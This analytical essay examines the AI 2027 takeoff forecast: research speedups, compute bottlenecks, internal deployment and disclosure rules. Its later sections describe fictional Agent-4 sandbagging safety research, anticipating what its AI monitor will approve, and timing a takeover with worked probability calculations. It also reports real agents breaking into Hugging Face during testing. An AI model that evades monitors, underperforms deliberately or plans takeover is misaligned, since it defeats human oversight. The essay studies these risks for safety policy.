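If a share *p* of the work is accelerated, the total speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), even if that share takes no time. A 50-fold speedup, which OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, therefore requires at most 2% of the work to stay at human speed. If the other 98% goes a hundred times faster, the total speedup is only about 34. The table shows the same limit for the other multipliers.

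| Multiplier | Stage in *AI 2027* | Most work that can stay at human speed | In a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SC | 20% | 400 hours |
| 25 | SAR | 4% | 80 hours |
| 50 | Agent-4 | 2% | 40 hours |
| 250 | SIAR | 0.4% | 8 hours |
| 2,000 | ASI | 0.05% | 1 hour |

Newman thought AI research includes far more than designing, running and analyzing experiments. Researchers also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety, and he expected some of this work to be hard to automate. He wrote that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to become a problem when engineers want only a twofold speedup.

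Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered this objection in advance. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and better choices shorten the list. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that not every bottleneck among many different activities can be avoided this way. He also expected AI to learn to run experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

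Greenblatt raised a stronger objection in the comments. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is by definition better than the best humans at the whole job, so no part of the job would still be done at human speed. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than a person. Pure mathematics, he argued, would surely advance more than a thousand times faster, however varied a mathematician's work is. Newman accepted that his argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had not realized that a SAR was meant to be good at nearly everything.

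The broad definition makes the multiplier easier to defend, but it also makes the milestone harder to reach, because every activity that resists automation adds to the time before the SAR arrives. Newman agreed that his real disagreement was with the forecast's human-only times. Kokotajlo thought the forecast already allowed for such bottlenecks, though he was very uncertain. He accepted Newman's separate criticism that forecasts made the way people make plans tend to be too early.

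Amdahl's law still applies directly to the superhuman coder, which by definition does only part of the job. Newman argued in *When Decades Become Days* that automating 80% of an engineer's work would fall well short of a fivefold speedup, because progress also depends on chips and data. Lifland answered that large coding projects require fuzzy skills, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that AIs would carry these skills over to other work. If so, AIs could take over the remaining human tasks soon after the superhuman coder arrives. Otherwise, the estimate that humans working without AI would need four years for the next step is probably too low.

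If 4% of the work stayed at human speed indefinitely, the multiplier could never exceed 25, and the takeoff would last about five years instead of nine months. Progress would still be much faster than it is today.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Greenblatt also considered computing power the more serious bottleneck and complained that Newman had hardly mentioned it. How much limited computing power matters depends on whether extra research labor can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

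Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use about 2% more computing power per researcher. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits research output however much labor is added. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a trucking firm needs one driver per truck.

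The table below shows what happens if research labor grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. It uses the standard formula and assumes the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Growth in research effort | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No growth |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |

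*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from headcounts, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which makes labor and computing power strong substitutes.

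Their other estimate measures computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for. These experiments get more expensive as the best models grow, and their price has risen faster than wages. Measured this way, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support the view that computing power and labor can substitute for each other almost freely or not at all, depending on how computing power is measured.

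Neither estimate is very reliable, because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with frontier experiments, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and that experiments used the other 90%.

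If the elasticity is below 1, a self-sustaining acceleration could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers alone would be enough to start one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. AIs could still speed up research until they reached the ceiling, but after that more AI labor would hardly help.

One way to raise the ceiling is to learn more from small experiments. If a result from a model a thousandth of the size holds for the full-sized one, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat the advantage from small experiments as fixed, but AIs might keep getting better at learning from them. Greenblatt guessed that a typical employee of an AI company was ten times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would be a hundred times better than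 that employee. The survey behind the takeoff forecast implies that it would be only about ten times better. The hope of escaping the bottleneck depends mostly on which estimate is closer.

Some improvements may also show up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress made training 1.5 times more efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at the frontier. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms help only while training compute grows, so capabilities would level off once the supply of chips stopped growing.

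Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so a severe compute bottleneck would tie progress to the growing supply of chips but not stop it. At that rate, though, capacity would grow only about 2.4-fold over the nine months of AI 2027's takeoff.

### Diminishing returns

Even with plenty of chips, each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, which helps only once. The number *r* from the takeoff argument measures how strong this effect is, and progress keeps speeding up only while *r* is above 1.

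Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, compares several estimates of *r* for software. Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, give 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. An earlier Forethought report by Eth and Davidson gives a range of 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill found 1.89 for language models, and Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess.

The last column gives the time a software-only acceleration would take, at each value of *r*, to double software efficiency ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes a month. This simple calculation assumes that AIs do all the research, that the amount they do grows in proportion to software efficiency, and that they never duplicate one another's work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

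| *r* | Source | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case | 41% shorter | 2.5 months |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill | 28% shorter | 3.5 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues | 15% longer | 21 months |
| 0.4 | Davidson and Houlden, low end | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |

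Values just above and just below 1 differ little in practice. At 0.83 the loop slows over time, but it still produces a thousandfold improvement in under two years. A value of 0.4 would effectively stop it. Forethought's range includes both outcomes, as well as one almost as fast as AI 2027's.

The calculation keeps *r* constant, although *r* would presumably fall as software approached its physical limits. It also leaves out the shortage of experiments, so a low elasticity would slow progress in every row.

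### Two ways to run out

Tadepalli's model combines diminishing returns with the problem of hard-to-automate work. In it, AI improves in what he calls capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, how much it gets done with each chip on the tasks it can already do. An explosion needs both to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

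Tadepalli estimated capability growth by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests. He calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If half of all research work still needed people, four doublings would bring that share below 2%, the maximum for a fiftyfold speedup. At 131 days per doubling, this would take about seventeen months. A 2,000-fold speedup requires a share of 0.05% or less, which would take eight doublings, or nearly three years, unless the doublings got faster.

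That would quickly end the Amdahl problem, but the estimate assumes that tasks are hard to automate because they are long. METR found that models could not design a useful test of an AI system, which may remain difficult even when the task is short.

Efficiency looks like a tighter limit than capability. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold. That gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), barely enough to keep the acceleration going. Returns for capability are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

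When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He stresses that this figure isn't a probability, since he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. No draw in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of draws in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of it could still prevent an explosion in draws where both conditions hold.

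### What AI companies have measured

Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject and controls what it publishes. These are the main figures from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Leaves out decisions about what to build |
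| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, so it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output | Four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, median of 130 people | Self-reported, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower |
| Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | The goal and the scoring are fixed in advance |
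| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher took | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | All 129 cases are ones in which the researcher had taken a detour |

The two largest gains are in writing code and in optimizing a program that is scored automatically. The next-step test comes closer to measuring research taste, but another copy of Claude judged the answers, and beating a person at a moment when that person went wrong is a low bar.

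Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

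Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquires good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That is a reasonable reply to critics who think only brilliant ideas matter, but it is less convincing as a reply to Newman, because somebody still has to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

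In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which was developed by Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth of its five levels of AI involvement, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the third level, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was fully autonomous.

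Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Tadepalli writes that the company sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated each for automation. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks humans still do.

The index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went no faster, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true figure is probably higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, but the index alone can't show how much higher. Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence of slower progress on real research tasks than the rapid rise in Anthropic's index might suggest.

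### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR asked whether AI is already improving itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Their calculation assumes that a company has to double its research effort to double its algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled annually in recent years. Historical data suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the next doubling to take the same time, those points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

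The observed gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. At 15% per point, output would have grown about ninefold. Anthropic's staff estimated that researchers now produce four times as much, which would mean about 9% per point. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point.

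Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger. An average since early 2025 could also understate the gain from the latest models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months, a sign that it finds them increasingly worth running.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, the same uncertain quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations. The calculation assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey. The 9% is probably too high, so this doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration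 has begun.

If an acceleration did begin, it might be brief. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip, and some of that work has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once those gains ran out, progress would depend on the parts of training that AI had improved least. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a "growth spurt", and while it lasted it could look much like the start of AI 2027's takeoff.

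In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave a median 8%. The AI 2027 scenario requires roughly that pace as soon as its superhuman coder arrives, since a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast. Both forecasts predate the 2026 measurements.

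## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it to customers. This practice, called internal deployment, speeds up events in *AI 2027* in two ways. OpenBrain's newest model starts improving its successor at once, without waiting for the safeguards and extra computing capacity that a public release would require. Outsiders see only older models, so they learn late how fast research is moving and have less time to object.

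A company could release each model on the day it finished training and still use it for its own research that same day, so the research doesn't depend on secrecy. Withholding the model mostly lengthens the company's lead, because rivals can't use it. In January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, while Agent-2 triples it. If rivals have only the equivalent of Agent-1, OpenBrain gains about a month of progress on them every month.

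Using models internally before release matters more to the schedule. If OpenBrain had waited to use Agent-3 for research until the public had a version of it, the superhuman coder would have started work in July 2027 instead of March. That four-month delay is nearly half the length of the nine-month takeoff.

### How far behind outsiders are

OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and partly because the company wants to focus on research. According to the AI Futures Project, the only people who know its full abilities are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies.

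The table shows how long each model stays out of public view. The last column gives the algorithmic progress OpenBrain makes during that time, measured in months of work by humans alone and calculated from the story's multipliers.

| Model | OpenBrain has it | What outsiders first see | Delay | Progress during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Rivals release models almost as good in July | 6 months | 28 months |
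| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain releases the smaller Agent-3-mini in July | 4 months | 22 months |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A whistleblower's memo reaches the *New York Times* in October | 1 month | 50 months |

The shortest delay in announcing a model hides the most progress. Even if a rule had made OpenBrain announce every model within a month, the public would have been about four years of human-paced research behind on Agent-4.

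Foreign governments also learn little about the strongest models. OpenBrain had promised Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, access to its models before deployment. But the company counted only external release as deployment, so in May the institute still knows nothing about Agent-2 or Agent-3. America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3 in August, five months after it first ran.

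Outside safety testers also get access late. They receive Agent-3-mini a week before its release, when Agent-3 has been writing OpenBrain's code for about four months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had pointed out this weakness three months before *AI 2027* appeared. An AI that works on its own company's research can do damage before it is released, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer and so can reasonably be tested just before they go on sale.

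### Whether withholding a model pays

Outsiders would fall this far behind only if the company gained more by withholding its best model than by selling it, gave research priority over products, and could keep the secret.

*AI 2027* accounts for the pressure to sell. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, so it depends on customers and investors. It releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous public model, and Agent-3-mini when they approach Agent-2's level. Between those releases it can wait because it is roughly six months ahead and still has older models to sell. Withholding models is much harder in a close race, as in Veld's story.

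The events of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 between July and September, which suggests it was not turning away from customers. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) recounts that in April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, after the model found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected competitors to develop similar abilities in six to eighteen months. With that much time, a company could hold back one model without immediately losing its customers to a better one.

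About five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Both companies gave danger as their reason, so neither case shows that a company will hide a model to gain research speed. Anthropic's own staff kept using Mythos Preview, so the effect on research was much the same as if speed had been the reason. But Anthropic also announced the model and published its test results. OpenBrain withholds its model and also hides what the model can do, and only the hiding keeps the public uninformed.

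### Research or products

FutureSearch had objected from the start that the *AI 2027* scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), it reviewed each company and found that only Anthropic was concentrating heavily on using coding agents to speed up research. OpenAI had moved toward consumers with its Sora video app and shopping features, although it had also built a coding agent, Codex. Google DeepMind's priorities had not changed, while xAI and Meta were focused on chatbot companions and their social networks.

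FutureSearch called this light evidence for a slower takeoff. It added that Anthropic was also the most safety-conscious of the companies, and so the most likely to slow down if its models became dangerous. It thought Google was too large, slow and heavily regulated to fill OpenBrain's role.

The check relied mostly on the products that companies were launching, which are a poor guide to how they use their chips. A company can automate research without abandoning its customers. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power and uses another 25% for experiments, leaving the rest for training, producing data and serving customers. The judgment on OpenAI also soon became outdated, because the company's use of coding AIs for research grew fast in the first half of 2026. By April 2026 FutureSearch itself thought it more likely that companies would increasingly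 withhold their best models.

The better argument for putting sales first is that the models may not yet speed up research enough to justify withholding them. Naam's data on real tasks, which cover Google as well as OpenAI, support this. If he is right, a company that withholds its models gives up revenue for a smaller research speedup than *AI 2027* assumes. He used little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, so his finding mostly leaves out the company that best fits the story.

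### The gaps in weeks

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public learns of it. Few documents give both the date a capability first existed and the date it became public, but the known cases fall in or near this range.

| System | Weeks inside the company | What happened next |
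|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 26 | OpenAI released it in March 2023 |
| Voice Engine | More than 52 | OpenAI long withheld this voice-cloning tool from general release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 6 | Anthropic announced it in April 2026, with restricted access |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 14 to 18 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | 5 to 14 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 |
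| Anthropic's "Model 4" | 1 to 9 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 |

The two OpenAI figures come from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that rules for such use were largely missing. It worried most about a misaligned AI taking part in its company's research, and about a small group gaining great power unnoticed.

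*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for Mythos Preview. In the last three rows, the count starts at the end of training and uses the months given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of METR's November 2026 investigation. METR used codenames for the models, and Anthropic's staff may have started using early versions before training ended.

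By this measure, *AI 2027* doesn't exaggerate. Agent-2 is unavailable to the public for about 26 weeks, as GPT-4 was, and Agent-3 for about 17 weeks, which is close to the figure for Model 2.

However, a long gap doesn't prove that a company is hiding anything. Maheshwari and colleagues note that companies spend the weeks or months before a release on safety testing, evaluation and further improvements. The effects of the gap have changed more than its length, because GPT-4 could do little AI research before its release, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models were already speeding up the company's work.

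How much these models sped up the work is uncertain. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to the strongest one put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what colleagues had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR measured only a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's models, so most of the reported productivity gain evidently did not translate into faster model improvement.

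METR's report appeared 14 to 18 weeks after Model 2 finished training. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, that delay covered six to eight months of normal progress. In AI 2027, Agent-3 is kept secret for four months, which cover about thirteen months of normal progress, counting growth in computing power at its ordinary rate. The real delay was almost as long as the fictional one but hid roughly half as much progress.

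Outsiders had evidence of the acceleration before they heard from METR, because Anthropic had already published estimates of it, according to Zvi. One, released alongside a new Haiku model, was about 1.7 times, and counting the latest internal models raised that to 1.9. But Zvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, a reading that the internal models ruled out.

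### Whether the secret keeps

Kokotajlo expects leaders to hide an AGI for longer than they hide today's models, even while it automates their research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and enemies who might shut them down. He thinks the secret would be easier to keep than those of earlier technology projects because automated research involves fewer people. The main exception would be an AGI whose training can't be concealed, such as one that learns from millions of conversations with customers.

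He also expects the company to tell the White House about the project. A President who first heard of it from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hides its work from the American public much more successfully than from China, whose last spy stays in place until August 2027. Kokotajlo sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This kind of secrecy mostly excludes people who might have asked for a slower pace, without slowing the rival down.

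So far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let an outside group, METR, test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR tied the tests to a period of time instead of a product launch, so it could examine models that might never go on sale. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary and so a weak source, adds that by 19 May none of the shared models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones. If that is right, any significant hidden lead from the start of the tests had disappeared within about three months.

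The companies cooperated on terms that would suit a project with something to hide. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. A company in OpenBrain's position could also decline to take part next time. The companies could redact their private information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant.

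Outsiders can also learn about internal models from what the models do, as happened in 2026 when agents under test broke into other organizations' systems. A company can't hide such an attack from its victim, but a model that quietly does research leaves no comparable trace outside the company.

Kokotajlo argues against secrecy mainly because it leaves too few people able to notice a mistake. In a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, one of the leaders' reasons for secrecy is mistaken. Their fear that someone will stop them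 is better founded, and it presumably grows as the model becomes more dangerous.

### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address internal use more directly than other laws. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), their provisions are nearly identical. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also state in incident reports whether an incident involved internal use, and send regulators a confidential summary of their assessments every quarter.

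OpenBrain could not avoid these duties by defining deployment as external release, but London would not receive the information under these laws. The public might not learn of a particular model either, because the framework describes methods and the quarterly summaries are confidential. Maheshwari and colleagues also note that companies have wide discretion over what to include.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes 85 months (about seven years) of algorithmic progress from July to September 2027, and a single quarterly summary would have to cover all of it. The company has superintelligence by the end of the following quarter.

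The European Union's AI Act is less clear. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most powerful ones, but it doesn't specify whether this includes models used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that using a system internally in the EU would trigger obligations. Nobody has yet tested the limits of those obligations, and OpenBrain could argue that it used Agent-4 only in the United States.

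Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which shows how to comply with the Act, must provide more specific information. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that they must describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AIs. If the Act covers internal models, signatories must also test those models for the ability to automate AI research. The six-month outline is the requirement best suited to a fast takeoff, since in *AI 2027* one written in March would have to cover Agent-4, but companies only have to provide a high-level description.

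Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a company write a new risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, rather than on a fixed schedule. The report would include an argument for why the model is safe to use. Under this rule, OpenBrain would have had to justify Agent-2 in January 2027, Agent-3 in March, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November.

Kokotajlo would go further and make much of this public. Once its models passed agreed test scores, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its argument that the public was safe and let employees criticize it without prior approval. Terrorists and foreign spies would learn some things sooner, but he thinks the openness is worth it. These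 measures could remove most of the delay before the public learns about the company's strongest models, but those models could keep improving their successors just as fast unless somebody acted on the information.

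## Handing work to autonomous agents, and when control is lost

Even if the public knew about every internal model, it would still need a way to stop one, and stopping one gets harder as a company hands more of its work to AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives its AIs authority in stages, usually because they have done well with the authority they already had. The table lists these stages through the race ending. The last three entries in the right-hand column are inferences from the plot.

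| Authority | When the AIs get it | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Gradually in 2026, fully by March 2027 | Whether the code works, and a small sample of how the AIs wrote it |
| Research management | January to June 2027 | Results on well-defined problems |
| Company strategy | From June 2027 | How short-term decisions turned out |
| Cybersecurity | By September 2027 | Reports from Agent-3, which is weaker than the model it watches |
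| Advice to government | By December 2027 | Whether the advice seems to work |
| Military | Data and cyber work from late 2026, advice to commanders by December 2027 | Whether a plan or weapon works, but not whom the AI serves |
| Factories | 2028 | How many robots they make, but not what the robots are for |

In AI 2027, people check each step at first. The personal assistants of mid-2025 ask before they buy anything, and AI 2027 compares Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management." By January 2027 every researcher at OpenBrain manages a team of AIs. By June most of the researchers have little left to contribute. When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply at once with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

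From June, Agent-3 also advises on how to divide up resources and handle the government. Executives are skeptical at first but come to rely on it because its short-term decisions turn out well. That record is weak evidence about larger decisions. Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear, which does the most harm when results are hard to judge.

Cybersecurity is probably the most dangerous responsibility to hand over. OpenBrain gives it to Agent-4 because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and China already stole one model in February. The theft reduces OpenBrain's lead and also gives the company a good reason to let its least trustworthy model guard its systems.

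OpenBrain could still take back any of this work during 2027, and the progress multipliers give a rough estimate of how much its research would slow. In June, research would slow by half if the remaining human researchers left. Stopping all use of AI would slow algorithmic research by 90% in June and by 98% in September. But going back from Agent-4 to Agent-3, as the safety team asks, would slow it by only about half. OpenBrain can still do that in October, as the slowdown ending shows, but in the race ending it no longer can by December.

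### Checking falls behind

In the AI 2027 scenario, people in April 2027 need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. If the estimate applies to a single copy and "several" means three, checking one day's output would take 600,000 working days. OpenBrain had roughly 3,000 employees in early 2026, and a staff of that size, doing nothing else, could check about 0.5% of each day's output.

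Faster thinking widens the gap. Agent-3 runs at about 30 times human speed, and the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times. If checking time grew in proportion to the work, checking one day's output from Agent-4 would take 1.5 million working days, two and a half times as much as before.

More reviewers could in principle cover the extra volume, but they would not make the work easier to understand. In AI 2027, Agent-4's internal language is as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's is for people, and Agent-4 can predict fairly well what Agent-3, its monitor, will approve.

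OpenBrain relies on weaker AIs to check what people can't. Agent-2 helps monitor Agent-3, and Agent-3 later reviews every line of code Agent-4 writes. These monitors would notice something crude, such as an obvious back door, but they are less suited to catching Agent-4 when it underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose or fix its misalignment.

The monitors catch Agent-4 only indirectly. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if they had been trying to do badly. Probes of the network's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms, so OpenBrain's researchers think something is probably wrong but can't prove it.

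Investigators had a similar problem in 2026, after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read the transcripts, so they had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

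GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR did not notice it lying about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The investigators did find it too charitable when it described one agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had given the submission a misleading label. OpenBrain's dependence on AI monitors is therefore one of the more realistic parts of the story, though in reality such dependence began about nine months earlier than the story predicted.

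### Why Agent-4 waits

Agent-4 could try to escape from OpenBrain, but it stays. Lifland explained on AXRP that an escaped copy would probably improve more slowly than the AIs still inside, because the leading companies control most of the chips. He added that the further it spread, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it.

By staying, the AI also gains power at little risk. Lifland expected a company to let such an AI make nearly all its strategic decisions within months, because its decisions would clearly be better. Officials would then adopt it because colleagues who used it were getting more done. Everyone involved can miss the point of no return because they see the system becoming more useful.

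A calculation with invented numbers shows why waiting is attractive at this stage. Suppose Agent-4 has a 10% chance of taking over if it acts in September, and a 90% chance if it can first put a loyal successor in place. It should wait unless people have more than about an 89% chance of stopping it in the meantime.

The later wait, from December 2027 to mid-2030, is harder to justify. If Agent-5 had a 99% chance of success and could raise it to 99.9% by waiting, even a 1% risk of losing its position in the meantime would make waiting a mistake. If an early attack had only a 50% chance, perhaps because the AI couldn't yet survive without human workers, waiting would make sense even at a risk of almost 50%. The 2030 date therefore depends on how much the AI needs its own factories.

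Lifland gave a similar explanation, that the AIs are in no rush. He acknowledged that it might be slightly odd for an AI to be so sure of its control but so unsure of its industrial base, and said the team had not thought much about the exact timing. He also considered solar flares and asteroids as risks of waiting. He was not persuaded that an AI would hurry because it loses access to a few galaxies every year, since they are such a small fraction of what it could have.

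Losing control of AI would not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources.

### When it would pay to act early

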